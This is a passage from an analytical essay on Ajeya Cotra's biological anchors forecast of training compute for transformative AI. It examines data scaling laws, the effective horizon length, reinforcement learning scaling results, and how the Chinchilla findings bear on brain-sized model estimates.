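| 10^17 | 6.8 × 10^16 | 0.7 |

GPT-3 was trained on less than a fifth of the samples that the law gives for its size, if one token counts as one sample. Because γ is below 1, the number of samples needed per parameter falls as models grow, to only about two for a brain-sized model.

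K and γ cannot be varied separately, because together they have to match what researchers have observed in existing models. If γ were 1 and K stayed at 1,700, a brain-sized model would need about 800 times as much data as the table shows. If K were instead lowered to about 10, so that a model of GPT-3's size still needed 1.7 trillion samples, a brain-sized model would need only 4.4 times as much.

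### An error in the brain estimate counts almost twice

In the formula, the brain's rate of computation sets both F and N, because N is proportional to F. Training compute therefore grows as F × F^0.8, or F^1.8, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate becomes a 63-fold error in training compute. The factor of ten for human engineering likewise raises the training compute estimate 63-fold on its own.

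The table follows the low, central and high values of Carlsmith's range through the formula, with H set to 32 subjective seconds.

| Brain FLOP/s | F | Parameters | Samples | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^14 | 3 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 10^15 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 10^17 | 10^18 | 3 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^35 |

Uncertainty of four orders of magnitude about brain computation becomes uncertainty of more than seven orders of magnitude about training compute. Cotra told Filan that brain FLOP/s is the most important number in the model, and that the full distribution for training compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

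### Learning to play a new video game

Cotra works through the formula for a smaller problem, which is to train a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. People take hours to get good at a new game, so she sets H to one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. Mice can learn fairly complex behaviours, and she guesses that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's. She settles on 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters, which is again a ratio of about 30. The calculation is then

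10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The report gives this result, but the formula printed beside it uses 10^11, the value of F, where the parameter count should be. With 10^11, the answer would be 4 × 10^26, about 17 times higher. The printed total is correct for the parameter count she chose, so the only mistake is in the formula.

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra calls optimistic for 2020, the training would cost about $200 million. It would take 65 billion samples of an hour each, or over 7 million years of play. She explains that nobody had yet trained such a model because the cost was high and the skill not very valuable. This explanation is reasonable, but the absence of such a model does not test the formula, because there would also be no such model if the method could never learn the skill.

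### The medians for a brain-sized model

Cotra is so unsure of H for a transformative model that she splits it into three cases (short, medium and long horizons), each covering three orders of magnitude. The other inputs stay the same across the cases. She gives every quantity a probability distribution and reports the median of the resulting training compute. Epoch AI's summary of the report, written with feedback from Cotra, gives slightly different central values.

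| Case | Median H | Central values multiplied (FLOP) | Median in Cotra's report | Centre in Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 10^32 |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 10^37 |

The printed constants do not reproduce the printed medians. For short horizons, 10^16 × 32 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 is about 2 × 10^32, twenty times the reported 10^31. Rounding probably explains part of this. The median H rises a thousandfold from each case to the next, so the median compute should too. Scaling from the medium case, the short and long medians should be about 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37. Both are about halfway between powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, so one writer could round 3 × 10^31 down to 10^31 and another up to 10^32. This would also explain why the report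 and the summary differ in opposite directions for short and long horizons.

The multiplied values are still about seven times higher than Cotra's own in all three cases. One possible reason is that the median of a product generally equals the product of the medians only when the distributions are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in H, but estimates calculated from the printed constants are likely to include it.

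Even the cheapest case was unaffordable in 2020. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 3 × 10^31 FLOP would cost $300 trillion, several times the world's yearly economic output. Karnofsky estimates that training on tasks that take days to months would cost around a million trillion dollars, much more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra's forecast therefore depends on cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending in later decades.

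### Anchors with and without a scaling law

The genome anchor uses the same data law with a much smaller parameter count. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Cotra sets N to this number and keeps F at 10^16. Her rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might manage a similar search. She assumes feedback as slow as evolution's, with a horizon of 1 to 32 subjective years, and gets a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Multiplying the central values gives about ten times as much. The gap is similar for the brain-sized model, even though the genome's parameter count is 400,000 times smaller, so the cause is more likely to be F or K than γ.

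Such a network would do over 10 million FLOP per parameter per second, compared with at most 1,000 in Cotra's range for ordinary networks. She doubts that researchers could design a network like this quickly. She finds it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve slow feedback.

Her main evidence against the genome anchor is weaker than it appears. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so on this hypothesis 7.5 × 10^8 parameters should be enough for the video-game learner. Assuming one sample per parameter, she puts the cost at $2.25 million and argues that someone would already have succeeded if it were so cheap. But at that size her own data law gives about 29 samples per parameter. That raises the cost to nearly $80 million, about a third of what she calculated for an ordinary network, and makes the absence of such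 a model much less surprising.

The lifetime anchor doesn't need a scaling law. Cotra multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds (about 32 years) it takes a person to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She raises the median to 10^27 because existing models learn far less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading. She then rules out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and gives less weight to values between 10^23 and 10^27, which moves the median to 10^28. She argues that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. The data law implies far more experience than one lifetime, because 6.5 × 10^14 samples of even one second each would add up to about 650,000 lifetimes of 32 years.

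The evolution anchor needs no scaling law either. Cotra assumes that on average 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each performing the 10^4 FLOP/s of a nematode worm, which comes to 10^41 FLOP over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons. She spent less time on this estimate than on the others. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the criticisms of it and makes an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

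| Anchor | Uses the data law | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | No | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Yes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Yes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Yes | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Yes | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | No | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Together, the four hypotheses that use the data law have 75 percent of the weight. Cotra told Filan that assigning these weights was the most subjective part of the exercise and that almost all the criticism she had received was about them. Equal weights gave a similar median date for transformative AI, but quite different probabilities for the first five to ten years.

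## How slow feedback multiplies the data needed

A data law gives the number of samples a model needs, but the compute per sample depends on how long the model has to run before anyone can tell whether it did well. If that takes a subjective hour, each sample requires 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP at Cotra's central figure of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The 6.5 × 10^14 samples that her law gives for a brain-sized model would then require about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, compared with 7 × 10^30 at one subjective second each.

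This running time is the effective horizon length, H, in Cotra's formula. She defines it as the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model must process, on average, before we can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model helps or hurts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, this may be the first discussion of horizons in the literature.

H can be longer or shorter than the task. If a game takes an hour and luck decides most games, a trainer needs many games to detect a small improvement, so H is many hours. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra guesses that H is much shorter for a model that answers such calls. Much of the training would go into producing sensible English, where feedback comes after about one token, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

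The table gives the ranges behind her short, medium and long cases for a transformative model.

| Case | Range of H | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours |
| Long horizon | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year |

Within each case, every factor of ten is equally likely. The 8.8 hours in the last row is probably an error for 1.7 weeks, because only a range starting at 1.7 weeks fits her median of one year and is as wide as the ranges in the other cases. Across all the cases, the shortest horizon is close to the shortest in use in 2020, and the longest is longer than a person in prehistory took to grow up and have children.

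### The case for long horizons

Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with how slowly neural networks learn. Professional players of StarCraft and Dota 2, two strategy games, train for a few years. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, and OpenAI's Dota 2 system trained on 7,000 years of Dota 2. A transformative model would have to learn much faster than these systems did, because it would face jobs and research problems that its training data did not cover.

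Cotra doubts that researchers will hand-write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person. She thinks they are more likely to reach that efficiency through meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning new things. But finding out which of two models learns better requires giving both time to learn. Natural selection compared animals in this way over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years. If training has to make the same kind of comparison, H could be about as long as a generation. Each sample might then take that long, but training would not necessarily require as much computation as evolution did.

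She imagines copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds over episodes that last several subjective years. The model would have to make thousands of forward passes per second, or training would take too long in real time.

The evolutionary argument is better as a reason to care about meta-learning than as a guide to H. Natural selection could act only through survival and reproduction, while a trainer can test a learner on a new skill after an hour. GPT-3 also picked up some ability to learn from examples in its input, although its training samples were single tokens. Cotra responded in 2020 that it had shown this ability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

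### Ways to shorten a horizon

Several training methods replace a slow signal with a fast one. A model can imitate records of expert behavior, so it gets feedback on each action without waiting for the consequences. People can also reward actions they expect to turn out well, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth years before the benefit shows. This takes little human time if a small model can learn to predict these rewards and then score the large model's actions.

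Another method builds long decisions out of short steps. People often reach a decision through a chain of reasoning steps that each take only moments. A developer could train a model on the individual steps, run it many times to produce a considered decision, and then train it to give that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, by searching through many moves and learning to imitate the result of the search.

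Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones without extra training. A model that learns the rules of arithmetic on small numbers might apply them to numbers of any length. In other cases, feedback takes a long time to arrive but the model has little to do while it waits. If the model makes an investment and the result takes a year to appear, the trainer has to simulate the year but does not have to run the model for all of it, and Cotra expects the simulation to take much less computation than running the model.

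She thought developers would need years to build the infrastructure and know-how for these methods, so an H of a few minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Her forecast did not include this change, so by her own reasoning it is too pessimistic about later years.

### Mixing short and long samples

Most tasks involve both fast and slow feedback. Cotra's example is a simulated body that has to learn to move and also which way to go. Controlling the limbs is complicated, but feedback comes after one time step. The direction is a simple choice between left and right, but the reward comes only after 10,000 steps to the left. If training takes N short samples and M long ones (N here is not the parameter count), the average is

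H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

The table works this out for different shares of long samples.

| Long samples | H (steps) | Share of running time spent on long samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 | 99.9% |

Long samples take up most of the compute once their share of the samples exceeds the ratio of the short horizon to the long one. If the short samples last a second and the long ones a year, that threshold is about one sample in 30 million. For a brain-sized model trained on 6.5 × 10^14 samples, about 20 million year-long samples would double the compute.

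Cotra writes that some people expect short samples to dominate the mixture, because predicting text or video teaches a model concepts that it can use for slower tasks after very little extra training. Others expect that 1 or 10 percent of the data must have long horizons. If those samples each last a year, even 1 percent gives an H of nearly four days.

The third view is that the number of samples falls steadily as the horizon gets longer. A fraction q of the data has a horizon of one second, a fraction q of the rest has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. Each step multiplies the horizon by 10 and the number of samples by 1 − q, so the total time for each group is 10 × (1 − q) times that of the one before. H is 4.4 years when q is 0.2 and 15 minutes when q is 0.8. When q is above 0.9, the total time shrinks from one group to the next, and at 0.95 H is about two seconds.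 Nobody knows q for a real task with anything close to this precision.

OpenAI's Dota 2 system is some evidence for the first view. By Cotra's account, a game takes about 20 minutes, but the system played well after training with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy. Cotra at first leaned towards the view that long samples dominate, but ended up very uncertain. She found this question to be an important source of disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

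### Measuring reinforcement learning in games

The effect of slow feedback is easiest to study in reinforcement learning. However, a game score is a poor substitute for loss because it can jump after a small gain in skill. In the shooting game StarPilot, a model gets one point for each enemy it shoots and ten for reaching the end, so a model that improves just enough to reach the end gains ten points at once.

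Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by measuring performance in compute. A model's intrinsic performance, I, is the least training compute with which a model of any size in the same family reaches the same score. They found that it follows

I^(−κ) = (N_c/N)^α + (D_c/D)^β,

where D is the number of interactions with the game, N_c and D_c are constants, and α and β determine κ. This has nearly the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' law for language models, and the best parameter count again grows with compute as C^a.

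They tested it on three Procgen games, which generate new levels at random, on a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and on a toy task of identifying handwritten digits.

| Task | Allocation exponent a | Data exponent γ |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | 0.40–0.65 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Naming digits | 0.66–0.80 | 0.25–0.5 |

Cotra's γ of 0.8 corresponds to an a of 0.56, which is inside this range, but the range is too wide to support one value over another. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents, because they took all the results for a given model size from different points in the same run instead of training separately for each compute budget. They suggest that more careful measurement might show the exponent to be about 0.5 everywhere.

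The multipliers differed far more than the measurement problems could explain. Dota 2 and the digit task with immediate feedback have similar exponents, but a model of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to make the best use of compute. Henighan and colleagues found a factor of only about 20 between small images and language. The 2,000-fold difference supports Cotra's decision to give slow feedback its own factor in the formula, though Dota 2 differs from naming digits in many other ways.

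### A constant plus a term for the horizon

To isolate the effect of the horizon, Hilton and colleagues changed how the training algorithm assigned credit in the digit task. At each step, the model receives a random digit and gets a point for naming it correctly. Its answer doesn't affect later digits. With a horizon of 1, the algorithm credits each answer with only its own point. With a horizon of h, it also credits the answer with points from roughly the next h steps, giving less weight to later ones.

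Those extra points have nothing to do with the answer, so they are pure noise. The variances of independent sources of noise add up, which makes the variance of the gradient approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2),

where Σ comes from the task and Π from the misplaced credit. At h = 1, the second term is zero. For larger h, it grows almost in proportion to h. Averaging over c times as many samples cancels out a c-fold increase in variance, so the number of interactions needed should be a constant plus a term proportional to h.

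Hilton and colleagues trained models with horizons from 1 to 256 and counted the interactions the models needed to identify 99 percent of digits correctly. The counts followed the predicted line closely, but less well for large models and short horizons. At very short horizons, the count fell as the horizon grew, probably because of poorly chosen training settings.

The constant matters because it can make up most of the data needed over a wide range of horizons. If a task needs 1,000 + h units of data, it needs 1,010 units at a horizon of 10, 2,000 at a horizon of 1,000 and 101,000 at a horizon of 100,000. A forecaster who multiplied by the time until the reward would expect the last case to need 10,000 times as much data as the first, when it needs 100 times as much. Cotra's formula can still be right, since she defines H by the data needed rather than elapsed time, but a forecaster cannot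 infer H directly from the length of a task. For long enough horizons, the constant becomes negligible and the data needed grows in proportion to the horizon, with the same exponent for model size. Hilton and colleagues do not know whether any realistic task has a horizon that long.

The toy task also leaves out much of what makes slow feedback hard. Every answer is scored immediately, so the model never has to search for a rare reward, and it needs no curriculum of easier tasks leading up to the hard one. In a real task, an early decision can change everything that follows, and a model early in training may never reach the reward. These difficulties could raise the data requirement well above the line. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how language models learn which of their actions earned a reward, rejects any universal multiplier based on the horizon alone. The noise also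 depends on how the actions are related, what the algorithm compares each reward with, and which sequences of actions the model tries.

### Can a forecaster estimate H?

Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that the horizon length, H, is of little practical use for predicting training compute. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it after months or years, a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude. But people probably learn much of how to run a company from feedback that comes far sooner, and nobody knows how to break the job down into shorter tasks or how much weight to give each.

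Measuring H directly is also difficult because it requires fitting a scaling law to the task, and even leading laboratories have got such fits wrong for language. The measurement would apply only to the training method used, since a curriculum or earlier training on another task can greatly reduce the number of long samples needed.

Epoch suggests dividing training into phases and estimating each one separately. Pretraining on text has a horizon of one token, while later training on human ratings has a longer one. The Epoch researcher who proposed this had not tested it, and in later discussion still recommended a broad distribution like Cotra's, but with more weight on short horizons because developers had already turned many problems with slow feedback into ones with fast feedback.

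*KLong* (2026) describes a language model that carries out very long tasks. A complete attempt can take more than 12 hours, so starting with reinforcement learning on whole tasks was infeasible. The developers first trained the model to imitate pieces of long attempts, then used reinforcement learning with a time limit that they raised in stages. A forecaster who took H to be 12 hours for all of training would overestimate how much training the model needed.

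### Newer scaling laws for games

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, corrected some weaknesses in the earlier measurements. They studied StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, and fitted rules for the batch size and learning rate before comparing model sizes. They trained models of several sizes separately at each compute budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for language models.

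The best model size grew as C^0.44 in StarPilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, which makes γ about 1.3. Size was measured in FLOP per frame of the game, so the comparison with parameter counts is not exact, but both exponents are closer to 0.5 than Dota 2's 0.76 is. With these exponents, data would grow faster than model size, contrary to Cotra's assumption.

To get a smooth measure of skill, Zheng and colleagues had pairs of trained models play the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. They used the results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. The rating rose by 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute, so a model with ten times the compute of another beats it about four times out of five. They fitted these trends to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, then trained a model for each game with 10^19 FLOP. Both models were rated about 80 points below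 the prediction. That error is modest for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it could also mean that the trend is starting to flatten.

In Craftax, the best model size fell and then rose again as compute increased. A larger model was ahead at 10^14 FLOP, a smaller one at 3 × 10^14, and the larger one again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the models first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting. Swapping one skill for another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from having been trained on more data. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

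### Reinforcement learning on language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. For example, the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a program checks the answer. The model's success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so it must eventually level off.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on such training. They described the success rate R with an S-shaped curve,

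R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R_0 is the starting rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. In their longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the model levelled off at about 0.65 on held-out problems. A power law fitted to the same half predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 if they left out more of the early training.

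The two formulas are more alike than these predictions suggest. When C is much larger than C_mid, the S-curve becomes A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. This is a power law that approaches a ceiling, much as loss approaches its floor. The power law failed because most of the fitted run came before C was that large.

The ceiling depends on the model and training method. A larger model trained with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute did better than the 8-billion-parameter one. Allowing solutions of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. At human reading speed, this lengthens the wait for a reward from just under an hour to about two hours. One would expect a slower start from a longer horizon, although longer solutions also take more compute to generate. Cotra's formula doesn't account for the higher ceiling, because in it a longer horizon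 only increases the compute required.

Shorter runs often cannot show where the ceiling is. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could not determine the ceiling reliably, so it used a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which approximates the middle of an S-curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the straight line with the S-curve on a 14-billion-parameter model. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the 200 training steps used for fitting. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

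These curves mostly follow one model as it trains, so they do not provide a new K or γ for Cotra's formula. The amounts of compute reveal more about her mixture of short and long samples. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Nearly all of its training therefore had a horizon of one token, which fits the view that short samples dominate. But developers have since increased reinforcement learning more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

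## What different scaling laws say about the same brain-sized model

Even at the shortest horizon, the estimated training compute for a brain-sized model depends heavily on the data law. The table applies four laws from earlier sections to a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters. It gives training compute first as 6ND and then by Cotra's method, which counts 10^16 FLOP for each sample of one subjective second.

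| Data law | Working | Samples | Samples per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) | Samples × 10^16 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, best use of compute | N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73, so C = 1.9 × 10^27 and D = C/(6N) | 1.1 × 10^12 | 0.004 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Kaplan, avoiding overfitting | D = 5,000 × N^0.74 | 2.6 × 10^14 | 0.9 | 4.6 × 10^29 | 2.6 × 10^30 |
| Cotra, one-second horizon | D = 1,700 × N^0.8 | 6.5 × 10^14 | 2.2 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 6.5 × 10^30 |
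| Chinchilla | D = 20 × N | 6 × 10^15 | 20 | 1.1 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^31 |

The largest run takes about 5,600 times as much compute as the smallest. The last two columns differ by a factor of 5.6 in every row, because 10^16 FLOP per sample is about 33 FLOP per parameter, rather than the 6 assumed by 6ND. Comparing figures from different columns can therefore mislead. Cotra's 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP looks close to the 1.1 × 10^31 that 6ND gives for Chinchilla's ratio, but that ratio requires nine times as much data as her law.

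Other versions of the same laws give different figures. *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022) states Kaplan and colleagues' compute rule with slightly different constants, which give 2 × 10^12 tokens and 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The Chinchilla row assumes that 20 tokens per parameter is right at every size. At this size, Hoffmann and colleagues' additive law with its original rounded constants gives about 650 tokens per parameter, which takes 3.5 × 10^32 FLOP of training compute. With the constants Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted, the law gives 12 tokens per parameter and 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

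Developers' choices fell between the two compute-optimal rules. Nardo found that in 45 language models from 2018 to August 2022, parameters grew about 3-fold a year and training data about 2.3-fold. For the same growth in compute, Kaplan and colleagues' rule would have had parameters grow 4.1-fold and data 1.7-fold, while the additive law would have had parameters grow 2.4-fold and data 2.8-fold. If both actual trends continued, the first brain-sized model would train on about 1.6 × 10^14 tokens, or half a token per parameter.

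### Chinchilla's effect on the anchors

When Hoffmann and colleagues' result appeared, readers of a forum post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* discussed what it meant for Cotra's forecast. Jacob Hilton, who later published the reinforcement learning measurements described above, pointed out that data now seemed to grow in proportion to N instead of N^0.8. A transformative model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would then need ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated, since 100,000^0.2 is 10. Hilton thought this would delay the forecast by a few years. But Cotra's distribution for the exponent already gave substantial weight to values of 1 and above, so nostalgebraist concluded that the result mattered less than it had first seemed.

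Hilton's calculation changes only the exponent, so it assumes that the old and new laws match for existing models. Another commenter re-ran a replica of Cotra's model with both the exponent and the constant changed. The commenter raised the exponent from 0.8 ± 0.2 to 1 ± 0.1, and the median data requirement for a trillion-parameter model from 10^11.2 samples to the 21.2 trillion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. This raised the median training compute by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, the 5th percentile by about 2 and the 95th by about 3.5.

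The table splits the increase for a brain-sized model into two factors. The first is the change at a trillion parameters, which comes from the constant. The second is 300^0.2, the effect of the steeper exponent between a trillion and 3 × 10^14 parameters. The second row gives the same two factors for the law printed in Cotra's report.

| Starting law | Samples at 10^12 parameters | Increase from the constant | Increase from the exponent | Total increase |
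|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica of Cotra's model | 1.6 × 10^11 | 134-fold | 3.1-fold | 420-fold |
| Cotra's printed law | 6.8 × 10^12 | 3.1-fold | 3.1-fold | 10-fold |

In the re-run, the constant accounts for about 2.1 orders of magnitude of the increase and the exponent for 0.5. This split depends on comparing the laws at a trillion parameters. If the laws are instead written as K × N^γ, K falls from 1,700 to about 21, so the whole increase comes from γ.

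The two starting laws differ 43-fold, so how far Chinchilla's ratio raises Cotra's medians depends on which law they are based on. A commenter on her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's median requirement as 22 trillion samples, which is close to the replica's 15 trillion for a brain-sized model and far below the printed law's 650 trillion. With 22 trillion samples, the short-horizon case comes to 7 × 10^30 FLOP, near her reported median of 10^31, but the medium and long cases come out about 4 and 14 times too low. Her medians are therefore probably based on much less data than her printed law gives, and 2.5 orders of magnitude is the better estimate of how far Chinchilla's ratio raises them.

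### Why a more efficient recipe lengthened the forecast

Cotra agreed that a brain-sized model would need more data than she had thought. She counted this as a reason to expect transformative AI later, but other changes outweighed it, and her overall forecast moved earlier.

This conclusion is odd because the discovery behind it made training cheaper. Nardo estimates that Google spent about $12 million training a 540-billion-parameter model and wasted $9 million of that by balancing parameters and data poorly. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split to Chinchilla's had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 by 2023. Their calculation assumes that developers had followed the old rule, which is unclear for many models.

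Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the forum discussion that such a saving ought to bring transformative AI closer. nostalgebraist agreed, but explained that the saving delays the biological anchors forecast because the parameter count there is fixed. The forecast date is when someone can afford to train a model that takes as much compute to run as a brain, so it does not change if smaller models become more capable in the meantime.

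Under the additive law, the loss of a brain-sized model depends strongly on how much data it is trained on. With the re-fitted constants, training it on the 1.1 × 10^12 tokens given by Kaplan and colleagues' compute rule leaves its loss 0.087 nats above the floor, nearly all of it from lack of data. A compute-optimal model with 400 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens reaches the same loss with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute. The largest Llama 3 model has about that many parameters and was trained on more than twice as many tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the brain-sized model would be only 0.008 nats above the floor. The first and last rows of the opening table therefore describe models of very different quality, and Chinchilla's result did not increase the compute needed to train either one.

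Cotra's method has a reasonable defence. When a model has far more parameters than its data can support, removing some of them hardly raises the loss. So if a task cannot be done with fewer than 3 × 10^14 parameters, it must also need enough data to make use of them, because otherwise a smaller model would do as well. This argument justifies using a compute-optimal data law only if one already believes that no model much smaller than a brain would be good enough.

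Critics of the method questioned that belief. One objection was that if developers can reach a given performance with smaller models and more data, forecasters should lower their parameter estimate. Another was that current scaling laws had always been uncertain for other kinds of data and architectures, and should not outweigh the fact that better models had become cheaper. Both objections seem right to me as arguments about the date of transformative AI, but neither gives a new parameter count.

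Nardo also argues for a shorter forecast because people learn from far less data than language models do, which leaves a lot of room for improvement if data is what limits these models. Nardo compares this to learning that a marathon runner with a good halfway time has been running with untied shoelaces. A commenter replied that the runner knows how to tie a shoelace, but nobody knew how to make networks learn from much less data, and research on such problems can stall for years.

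### Does the brain follow such a law?

A person of about 32 has lived for 10^9 seconds. If each second is one sample and each synapse one parameter, a brain with 10^14 synapses has received 10^-5 samples per parameter, and one with 3 × 10^14 synapses has received about 3.3 × 10^-6. Chinchilla's ratio is about six million times the second figure.

The result depends on what counts as a sample. The table uses 3 × 10^14 parameters and several rates that forecasters have proposed.

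| Unit | Units per second | Units in 10^9 seconds | Units per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of experience | 1 | 10^9 | 0.000003 |
| Token at reading speed | 5 | 5 × 10^9 | 0.00002 |
| Bit of conscious processing | 50 | 5 × 10^10 | 0.0002 |
| Bit of sensory input, lower estimate | 10^6 | 10^15 | 3 |
| Bit of sensory input, higher estimate | 10^7 | 10^16 | 33 |

If the brain's data is counted in sensory bits, its ratio of data to parameters is similar to a language model's, even though a token can carry up to about 16 bits. But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, gives two good reasons to doubt that raw sensory input explains human learning. First, most of the input is redundant, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen, and estimates of the information in an image are usually a few hundred or thousand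 tokens. Second, blind and deaf people miss much of this input, yet their general reasoning ability is often normal.

If people do learn from much less data, one explanation is that the brain is undertrained for its size. Doubling an animal's training data means doubling its childhood, which makes it more likely to die before it reproduces. A larger brain uses more energy, but that may be less of a disadvantage than a longer childhood. Evolution would then have produced a brain that is larger for its data than a developer would choose, since doubling model size costs a developer the same as doubling data. A commenter on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* concludes that a model much smaller than the brain might match it if trained on enough data.

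Taken at face value, the re-fitted additive law supports this. A brain-sized model trained on 5 billion tokens would be 0.59 nats above the floor, and a compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with 1.6 billion parameters and 35 billion tokens. That is about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. GPT-2 already seems to predict the next token better than people do, so the comparison is not absurd for prediction. But people can do much that GPT-2 could not, so either the brain learns more from its data than a transformer would, or the loss on text does not measure most of what the brain learns.

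The brain might instead have a better learning algorithm. People can choose what to look at and ask questions, and they move from simple to harder material over many years. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives reasons to doubt this explanation too. Children often watch the same video hundreds of times, and no learning rule modelled on biology has clearly beaten the gradient method that artificial networks use. In narrow comparisons on small datasets, artificial networks also learn about as efficiently as animals.

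The essay proposes that size itself is the advantage. Larger networks learn more from each example, and a network far too large for its data might generalize unusually well if trained on a small, varied dataset with very large updates. The idea is speculative, but developers could test it by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. If it is right, a brain-sized network might need much less data than Chinchilla's ratio implies, and cutting the parameter count would be a mistake.

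A third explanation is that evolution supplied the missing data. On this view, a newborn's brain resembles a pretrained network, and a lifetime of learning is only the last stage of its training. The main objection is that the genome is too small. Its 7.5 × 10^8 bytes are 6 × 10^9 bits, or one bit for every 50,000 parameters of a brain-sized model, and much of it has to describe the machinery of cells. The genome therefore cannot hold anything like a trained set of connections. It could hold a good layout and a good learning rule, which take few bits to describe, but that would make this explanation a version of the second one.

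No one has established which explanation is right, and they affect forecasts differently. If the brain is undertrained, a forecast based on its size overestimates how many parameters a model needs. If the brain learns in a better way, a law measured on transformers doesn't describe it, and a transformer of the same size might need far more data to match it.

### Starting from loss: the Direct Approach

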